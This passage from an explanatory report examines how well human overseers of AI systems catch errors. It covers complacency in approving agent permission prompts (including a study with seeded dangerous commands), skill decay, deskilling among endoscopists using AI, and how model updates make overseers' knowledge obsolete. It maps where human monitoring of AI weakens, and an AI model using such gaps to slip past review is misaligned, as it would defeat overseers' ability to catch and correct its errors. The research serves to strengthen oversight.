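To tell the last two columns apart, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained errors, including any that nobody noticed. The company also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the product.

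Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so a fall in interventions doesn't measure overseers' vigilance any more than a rise does.

### How many dangerous commands people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

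This study measures missed errors directly, and it suggests that repeated approval makes people careless within a single session, but it can't show what happens over months. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start, and nobody's own project was at risk. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

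Automatic approval looks less reckless if users who read every prompt catch only about one dangerous command in seven, because those who stop reading lose little protection. The company's real-world figures are less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little when most commands are safe, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, possibly because they save their scrutiny for larger decisions.

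The February figures predate 14 August 2026, when the automatic check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, including those for individual users. A future rise in the share of sessions without manual approval may therefore reflect the new default rather than growing trust.

### Complacency in experts and novices

Researchers found complacency in aviation and process control long before coding agents existed. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attributed both complacency and automation bias mainly to how operators divide their attention between several tasks.

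*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring how prone people are to complacency, cites cases of it among both experts and novices. In research it describes, people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* adds that complacency and automation bias both tend to get worse when workload is high.

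Before their experiment with programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described becoming complacent: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

People may also rely more on AI simply because they have just used it. In one of the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI for the rest. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Yet on easy tasks, AI saved neither time nor effort on average. The experiment did not measure how many errors participants missed.

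Experience can improve an overseer's knowledge and reduce their attention at the same time. A simple equation separates the two effects:

detection rate = share of flawed outputs examined closely × share of those recognised as flawed

Suppose a new overseer looks closely at 80% of flawed outputs and recognises the flaws in half of those, for a detection rate of 40%. After a year, the same person looks closely at only half of all flawed outputs but recognises the flaws in 80% of those, so the detection rate is still 40%. Both the view that overseers improve with practice and the view that they grow complacent would be right about this person, but an employer who measured only the detection rate would conclude that the year had made no difference.

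The remedies differ too. A course on typical errors would do little for overseers who have stopped looking, and those who don't know what a wrong answer looks like would not be helped by a reminder to concentrate. Better-aimed supervision means examining fewer outputs while still picking out most of the flawed ones. To do this, overseers need cues about which outputs to examine, and silent defects provide very few.

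### Eight tutors over three months

Few researchers have followed the same overseers for long. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

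Practice alone didn't make most of the tutors feel more capable. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor rated their own mastery higher, and some rated theirs lower. The tutors didn't know whether their feedback had any effect, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it to change the assistant. They were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another.

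In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer, as the tutors had been asking. Mastery ratings then rose for every tutor but one, whose rating stayed the same.

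This fits the idea that people need feedback to learn from practice, but Faas and colleagues made all the changes at once, had no comparison group and observed the new interface for only about three weeks. People can also feel competent without catching errors, as the confident programmers showed. Faas and colleagues did not measure error detection, and could not easily have done so, because nobody had defined what counted as an error. Two tutors who disagreed about how much help a hint should give might both have been right by their own standards. An organisation has to agree on what counts as an error before it can find out whether its overseers are improving.

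### A study that would settle the question

To find out whether experience helps, researchers would have to control how much of it people get. They could recruit overseers who know the subject but have never used the system, and test their knowledge of the subject without AI. They would randomly assign each person to review 10, 50 or 250 outputs a week for six months, and tell half of each group which errors they had missed. They would keep measuring everyone they could, including people who lost interest in the work, so that they didn't mistake a change in who remained for learning.

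At the start and after one, three and six months, each overseer would review a batch containing seeded errors and sound outputs. Some errors are much harder to catch than others, so each one would have to appear equally often at every stage. The researchers would record detection rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and each person's confidence.

An announced test might make people unusually careful, so researchers should plant some of the errors in ordinary work without warning. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar method called "habituation testing", in which reviewers see proposals with serious errors and the software blocks the action before it can do harm. Researchers could also vary the number of sound outputs between a visible failure and the next seeded error to measure how long people stay alert.

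Such a study would need far more people than the experiments so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 50% and 60%, researchers need about 385 independent judgements of flawed outputs in each group. They need more if each person makes several judgements, because those judgements are not independent. If each overseer judges 20 seeded errors at each stage, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 1,100 judgements per group. That requires 56 overseers per group, or about 340 people across all six groups. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with two silent defects each.

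If overseers' ability to tell errors from correct output (d′) rose with practice whether or not they learned what they had missed, experience alone would be enough. If it rose only with feedback, employers would have to provide feedback. A lower detection rate among the most practiced overseers would suggest complacency, and their false-alarm rate would help show whether they had stopped reading or just wanted more evidence before objecting.

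An employer could run a smaller version with its next intake by planting the same errors in every newcomer's work and choosing at random who sees their results immediately and who sees them after three months. Everyone would eventually get the training, and comparing the two groups at three months would show how much people had learned without it.

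## How quickly competence is lost and how it is kept

An overseer who has learned to catch an AI system's errors can lose that ability. Psychologists call the loss of skill through lack of practice "skill decay", and they call it "deskilling" when the cause is that a machine has taken over the task. Organisations can lose knowledge too, for instance when experienced people leave or work stops for a while. All of this can happen to an oversight team, whose members may go months without handling a serious failure and may no longer do by hand the work they check.

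### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. It measured the loss as an effect size, d, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Immediately after training, d was −0.01, which is almost no loss. After more than a year without practice, it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform worse than about nine in ten newly trained people.

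Most of these results came from laboratories, and few early studies followed people for long. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis with about seven times as many results, gives monthly rates of skill decay for procedures that involve some physical movement.

| | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month without practice, in standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Time until half of the gain from training is gone | about 6.5 months | about 13 months |

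Accuracy matters more than speed for oversight, and it fades sooner. After six months away, a person may still work at close to their old pace but make noticeably more mistakes, and a manager who looks only at the amount of work done would see little wrong. Speed and accuracy decline at similar monthly rates, though, so if the loss is steady, speed would last longer partly because training improves it more to begin with.

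Arthur and colleagues also found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. This result applies to people who did not rehearse the task in their heads, because they counted such rehearsal as practice and excluded studies that included it. Some researchers had expected cognitive skills to last longer because people can rehearse them mentally. An overseer who regularly talks through old failures with colleagues may keep more of the skill.

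Earlier studies that Arthur and colleagues reviewed found that people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as pre-flight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. An oversight team's procedure for suspending an AI system and telling everyone who depends on it is also a fixed sequence. Overseers may need it only once in two years, and they are likely to have forgotten part of it by then.

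One protection is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first getting the task right. According to the earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues drew on, it is the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. In one experiment, soldiers who practised taking apart and reassembling a machine gun beyond the point of mastery forgot less of the procedure. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found a moderate overall benefit that varied with the task, the amount of extra practice and the time before the test.

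Extra practice in a single sitting may not help for long. In 2005, Rohrer and colleagues had students learn geography facts or word definitions, and had some of them keep practicing well past their first perfect score. These students remembered far more than the others a week later, but most of the advantage was gone within a few more weeks. An employer with two days for training would probably do better to hold the second day a month or two after the first.

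### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots supervise automation for most of a flight, so they were an early test of whether supervising a task erodes the skill needed to do it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator. According to Inside Science, the researchers first switched off the autopilot, so that pilots had to follow the computer's instructions by hand, then removed those instructions, and finally removed all remaining help.

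The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely flew manually. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that keeping up such a mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

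Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks. One possible reason is that pilots who keep following the flight in their heads are practising, even with their hands off the controls. But the link is only a correlation, and less able pilots may be more prone to mind-wandering. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they couldn't show that the pilots' thinking had got worse, and it may always have been the harder part.

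The distinction still matters because overseers of AI systems do little by hand, so almost all the skills they could lose are the kind the pilots had trouble with.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were part of a larger trial in which the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it.

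The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, to allow for the time the endoscopists needed to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the tool arrived (795) | Afterwards (648) |
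|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The figure in the first row fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. The figures in the other three rows did not change significantly.

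The first row gives the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found at least one adenoma. An overseer's detection rate, by contrast, is the share of existing problems that the overseer catches. The same share can't be calculated for adenomas because nobody knows how many the patients had. The adenoma detection rate can therefore fall either because endoscopists miss more adenomas or because their patients have fewer.

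### Objections and the reply

Much of the criticism starts from this ambiguity. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Among patients examined without AI, those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences.

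The results with AI also fit a change in patients. During the second period, endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the tool on, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. A randomised trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the rate for these patients without the tool would have been about 21%, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without it. A change in patients could therefore account for the whole pattern without any loss of skill.

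Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study lacks withdrawal times, which are how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Rushing this inspection means missing adenomas, and the endoscopists may have hurried because they had so many more patients.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the lack of significant change in the other outcomes is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is less convincing for the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate. The drop probably missed significance because the number varies so much between patients. The rates for advanced adenomas and cancer held up, but Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University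 of Pennsylvania, explains in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that large growths are easier to see. Endoscopists whose attention had slipped might still have found them.

Siddique also concludes that the best endoscopists have the most to lose, because the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as another possible explanation. One centre's rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%. The combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. It is unfair to leave out the centre with the most striking result, but doing so shows how much the overall finding depends on it.

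The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". They argue that if a tool reliably spots adenomas, an endoscopist may sensibly spend less effort on finding them and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. This becomes dangerous only if the hospital does nothing to preserve the skills it will need when the tool fails or misleads.

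In their reply, printed beside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three researchers from the Polish study described their work as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also repeated a suspicion that, if using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, earlier randomised trials have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with artificially poor unaided work.

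If endoscopists were forgetting, the change was oddly fast. After the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, they did an average of only about 40 each with AI, and nearly as many without it. People with decades of experience shouldn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially as they never stopped practising. If the drop was real, they were more likely searching less carefully because they had come to expect help. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Less careful searching should also be quicker to reverse than forgetting.

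### After the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens when AI assistance stops. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The trial followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

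| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

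The less experienced group's rate was almost the same before and after AI, once adjusted for who did each colonoscopy and for the patients' characteristics. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept more than half of its gain, mostly because three of its seven members, who had started with lower rates than the rest, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The other four went from about 37% before AI to 39% after it.

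Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance while using AI could disappear after AI is removed. But the Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about 5 points. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout, and it ran for years, so the less experienced endoscopists' ordinary progress could have hidden some deskilling.

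A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that its endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in colonoscopies without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in some way that the researchers did not record.

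The Polish and Norwegian studies both examine how well endoscopists find growths by themselves after using AI, but neither tested how well they supervise it. Endoscopists need unaided detection to notice growths the tool has missed, but supervision also means rejecting false marks and realising when the tool has stopped working properly. Someone could get worse at unaided detection and better at those other two tasks. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to include planted misses and false marks in recorded colonoscopies and test the same endoscopists before and after months of using the tool.

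### How organisations forget

A team's competence can fall even if none of its members forgets anything, because people leave and others take their place. Economists usually describe an organisation's know-how as a stock that leaks:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of period t, q(t) is the experience gained during that period, and λ is the share of the old stock that survives into the next period. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and K is the total of all its past experience, as the ordinary learning curve assumes. If λ is below 1, recent experience counts for more than old experience.

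Suppose an oversight team catches and discusses 20 flawed outputs a month and keeps 96% of its experience from one month to the next. Its experience will level off at 20 ÷ (1 − 0.96), or 500 outputs, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If the company then suspends the AI system for six months, the team's experience will shrink to 500 × 0.96⁶, or about 391. If each doubling of experience cuts misses by a fifth, as in the earlier power-law example, a team that missed 10% of flaws before the break will miss about 10.8% after it.

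How much this matters depends on λ, and estimates of λ vary widely. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the building of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept only about 75% of its know-how from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year. In 2007 Peter Thompson studied the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated a much smaller loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month.

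C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 estimate for aircraft, based on production of Lockheed's TriStar airliner, is close to Thompson's. When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, each aeroplane began to need more labour. Forgetting can explain this increase, whereas on an ordinary learning curve the labour needed would have kept falling as the total number built grew. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience a year, or 4% a month.

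| | Monthly λ | Left after six idle months | Left after a year | Miss rate after six idle months, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 0.75 | 18% | 3% | 17.4% |
| Thompson, ships | about 0.95 | 74% | 54% | 11.0% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 0.96 | 78% | 61% | 10.8% |

The miss rates in the last column are only illustrations. All three studies measured the labour needed to build something, and nobody has estimated λ for a team that looks for errors. Thompson studied the same yards as Argote's team but got a different estimate, which shows how sensitive such estimates are.

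It is not clear how much of the loss comes from turnover. Argote and her co-authors found no sign that turnover explained the loss at the shipyards. At Lockheed, turnover and layoffs are more plausible causes, especially because seniority rules moved workers into unfamiliar jobs whenever the company dismissed others. In 2011 Guy David and Tanguy Brachet separated the effects of turnover and individual skill decay, using ambulance company records that showed who had worked on each call. Turnover contributed about twice as much to the loss.

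Turnover limits how high λ can be for an oversight team. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and take what they know with them, λ cannot be higher than about 0.976 a month, even if the others forget nothing. An organisation can raise this limit by recording or passing on what people know before they leave. It could keep a searchable record of every serious failure and how someone noticed it, or have each leaver review cases alongside a successor for a few weeks. A new version of the AI system can also make part of the stock useless at once.

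In this model, improvements to an AI system can leave the team less prepared for the failures that remain. If the system makes half as many errors and the team still catches the same share of them, q falls by half, and eventually K does too. Seeded errors can make up the difference, since the team also learns from these.

### When to hold refreshers

How often people need refresher training is an old question, particularly in the armed forces. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) explains in a review of the research that soldiers have to stay ready for tasks some of them will never perform for real. An overseer who is there to halt a system in an emergency must also stay ready for a task they may never perform.

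The meta-analysis of procedural skills offers a starting point for scheduling refreshers. If people lose half of their gain in accuracy after 6.5 months, and the loss is steady, they lose a quarter after a little over three months. An employer who accepts that loss could hold refreshers every three months. Overseers who still catch errors every week need refreshers less often for routine review than for emergency procedures.

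In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the 3-, 6- and 12-month groups. Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, against nearly 50 in each of the other groups, so the monthly group's success may partly reflect keener participants. Still, the result suggests that yearly training is too infrequent. Chest compression is also a mostly physical skill, and people usually lose cognitive skills faster.

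What people do in a refresher matters as well as when they do it. Arthur and colleagues found that people retain more when they are tested under conditions similar to those they learned in. Overseers should therefore practise on the interface they use at work, under similar time pressure. A quarterly slide show would give them little practice, even if it kept to the refresher schedule.

Scoring the first few cases separately is also important, because an overseer has no time to warm up in an emergency. People often recover quickly once they start again, so an average over a whole session can hide how rusty they were at the beginning. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies this mixture of remembering and relearning as a weakness of research in the field.

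### Regular work without the AI

Refreshers take people away from work, but organisations can also build practice into the work by switching the AI off for part of it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for endoscopists, either in real procedures or in simulations, and Siddique thinks they may need such practice to preserve their expertise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

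The evidence for this is thin. The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on a large share of their days, yet their unaided detection fell, if the study is right. Either the unaided days were too few, or doing the task isn't enough when people expect to have help again the next day. The Norwegian endoscopists performed as well after using AI as before, but this doesn't show whether they recovered a skill or never lost it. To test whether unaided work preserves skill, researchers would need to randomly assign endoscopists to different amounts of it.

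Practising without AI can also harm the people whose cases are being handled. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway found polyps in more patients when they had AI, so a patient examined without it may go home with a polyp it would have caught. Overseers who review documents or images can avoid this by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that they get practice and the case still benefits from both opinions. An endoscopist can't easily do the same without inspecting the bowel twice.

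Hospitals that adopt AI should also audit performance with and without it separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. If an oversight team's results hold steady with the AI but worsen without it, its manager can expect the team to perform worse than it used to when the system goes down.

### How pilots and nuclear operators requalify

American regulations require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, who supervise highly automated systems, to have worked a minimum amount recently and to take regular tests. The regulations don't rely on employers to judge when skills need attention.

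| | Recent work | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Airline captains | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | A proficiency check at least every 12 months, plus a further check or a simulator course so that no more than six months pass without either |
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | An operating test every year and a written examination every two years |

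A reactor operator who falls short of the quarterly minimum has to work at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Between tests, operators commonly spend about one week in five or six in training, much of it in a simulator of their own control room. European airlines have to check their pilots every six months.

These intervals come from regulators' judgement and long experience. Neither profession seems to have tested them by randomly assigning people to longer or shorter intervals, which would be hard to justify when a failure could kill hundreds. Both have good safety records, but they also have reliable equipment, strict procedures and a culture of reporting mistakes, so no one can tell how much the tests contribute.

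Regular checks do not protect skills that they leave out. The airline pilots Casner studied had to pass regular checks, yet many of them had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. Hawley found something similar among Patriot crews who had qualified on set drills. A requalification test for overseers would have to include failures they haven't rehearsed and some cases with the AI switched off.

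The EU's AI Act sets no interval for retesting overseers, so deployers must choose their own. The rule for reactor operators returning from an absence is probably the easiest to copy. An overseer returning from three months' leave could work alongside a colleague for the first week, each recording their judgements separately. The overseer could go back to reviewing alone once their judgements agree about as often as they did before the leave.

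## Whether competence carries over to a new model or interface

An overseer who passes every refresher may still be out of date, because part of what they know is about one version of one system. A radiologist may have learned that an AI tool misses small bleeds close to the skull, that a mid-range probability usually means the scan is blurred, and which menu has the button to suspend the tool. The radiologist's knowledge of the brain would still apply to the next version, but that version might find small bleeds and miss older bleeds, or give blurred scans a high probability, and its developer may have moved the suspend button.

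Outdated knowledge of a tool can be worse than none. Someone who learned that an earlier version was reliable on large bleeds may no longer look at those scans closely, while a newcomer has no reason to trust the tool on any particular kind of scan.

### A better model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

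Some invented numbers show how this could hurt patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version is wrong about 50, none of them elderly, and the doctor catches 40 of those mistakes. The new version is wrong about 20, all of them elderly, and she catches none. The number of mistakes she misses doubles from 10 to 20, even though the system makes 60% fewer.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in an online game where players worked with an AI called Marvin that labelled objects as defective or sound. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they had the right answer computed instead. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that players could learn only where Marvin went wrong, such as on blue squares, and not how to judge the objects themselves.

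Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced no new kinds of error, for instance by limiting the mistakes to small blue squares, players earned more. When the errors moved to other objects, players earned less than those whose Marvin had never changed, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments made this result likely. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and at most 3.4 cents after it, a gain of at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Wrongly accepting one recommendation cost more than that. Where missed errors do less harm, a better model can more easily make up for the confusion an update causes. But players saw the result of every decision, and overseers who don't would probably take longer to relearn when to trust the model.

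### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is still right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers of a widely used system can't track what each user trusts, so the researchers also propose a score that ignores trust:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

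In the doctor's case, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, a score of 97.9%. The score looks excellent because it doesn't account for where the 20 new mistakes fall. An organisation that wants to protect its overseers also has to ask whether those mistakes are in cases the overseers have stopped checking.

Ordinary training does not by itself make an update compatible with the version it replaces. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans, then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. These scores may be unusually low, because few commercial updates replace a version trained on 200 examples.

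Developers can improve compatibility by changing what they penalise in training:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version preserve more of the old one's correct answers. In the experiments, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a lot of it removed much of the new version's improvement. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) connects this work with an existing design guideline, "Update and adapt cautiously", under which developers should limit disruptive changes.

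### Updates to language models

Language models also get worse at some things when developers update them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, although the model's name was the same. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found that updated language models got some questions wrong that earlier versions had answered correctly. The paper's training method reduced these new errors by up to 40%.

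Neither study tested overseers, and no published experiment appears to have switched experienced reviewers from one language model to another and counted the errors they then missed. Stringham's work on school mathematics suggests that a reviewer who had learned all five of GPT-3.5's weak spots would find at least four of them out of date after moving to GPT-4o.

### Seven weeks with one model

Frequent model replacement gives reviewers little time to learn each model's weaknesses. For example, suppose a reviewer sees 50 outputs a day, 1 in 100 outputs is flawed, and the employer replaces the model after seven weeks. In those 35 working days, the reviewer sees 1,750 outputs and about 17 errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and isn't told about the rest can learn from only eight or nine. A type of failure that accounts for one error in 20 has about a 42% chance of not appearing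 among the 17.

The median time a model has stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance from the research organisation Epoch AI, is roughly seven weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024. GPT-4 led for about a year, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports, and no later model has led for nearly as long.

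A given team may change models less or more often than every seven weeks. A hospital may keep the same model for years after better ones appear, because changing it would mean new contracts and new safety checks. If the model were replaced once a year, the reviewer in the example would see about 125 errors from each model. Other teams may face more frequent changes if their supplier updates the model without renaming it.

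Frequent model replacement matters less when more of a reviewer's experience carries over to the next model. The next table shows a reviewer who has spent almost a year on the job, has learned of every error and is about to start on a seventh model. It uses the invented learning curve, on which the miss rate starts at 20% and falls by a fifth with each doubling of practice.

| Experience that carries over to each new model | Miss rate when the seventh model arrives | Miss rate seven weeks later |
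|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| Half | 8% | 6.4% |
| All | 4.5% | 4.3% |

If none of a reviewer's competence carries over, they are a beginner again every seven weeks. Keeping half of it removes most of the danger on the first day, but they still never get as good as a reviewer who loses nothing.

An employer could estimate the real figure by testing experienced overseers and newcomers with equal knowledge of the subject on both models:

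carry-over = experienced overseers' lead on the new model ÷ their lead on the old model

The lead is the difference in sensitivity (d′) between experienced overseers and newcomers. If experienced overseers score 2.2 on the old model and 1.7 on the new one, and newcomers score 1.2 on both, the lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, so half of it has carried over.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Skilled people can make mistakes with a new interface even when the underlying task is familiar. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the throttles at the same time, and ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station to take over the speed. During the transfer,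 the steering moved to that station too, without anyone noticing.

The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering worked throughout, but the transfer had centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left because it had needed a little right rudder to stay on course. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of its two propeller shafts because the throttles were not linked, and the turn became sharper. The crew recovered control after about three minutes, too late to avoid the tanker. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

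According to the board's findings, reproduced by the boating magazine PassageMaker, an emergency button on the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. The US Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) says that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure.

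The ship had received its touch-screen system around April 2016. Jeffery Butler, the chief responsible for training the sailors who steered, testified that his own training on it consisted of about an hour's tutorial and the technical manuals. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports that he had asked for technicians, who never came, and had trouble finding experienced people because no other ship in the 7th Fleet had the system. More than a year of using the system had not made up for the lack of training. Ordinary steering gives a crew little practice in recovering from a mistaken transfer.

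The Navy found that some of the sailors on watch had recently come from another ship with significantly different steering controls (KPBS, 2017). Singapore's investigators concluded that nobody had compensated for these differences, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Experience on a nominally identical system might not have been enough either, since consoles and software versions varied from ship to ship (ProPublica, *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*).

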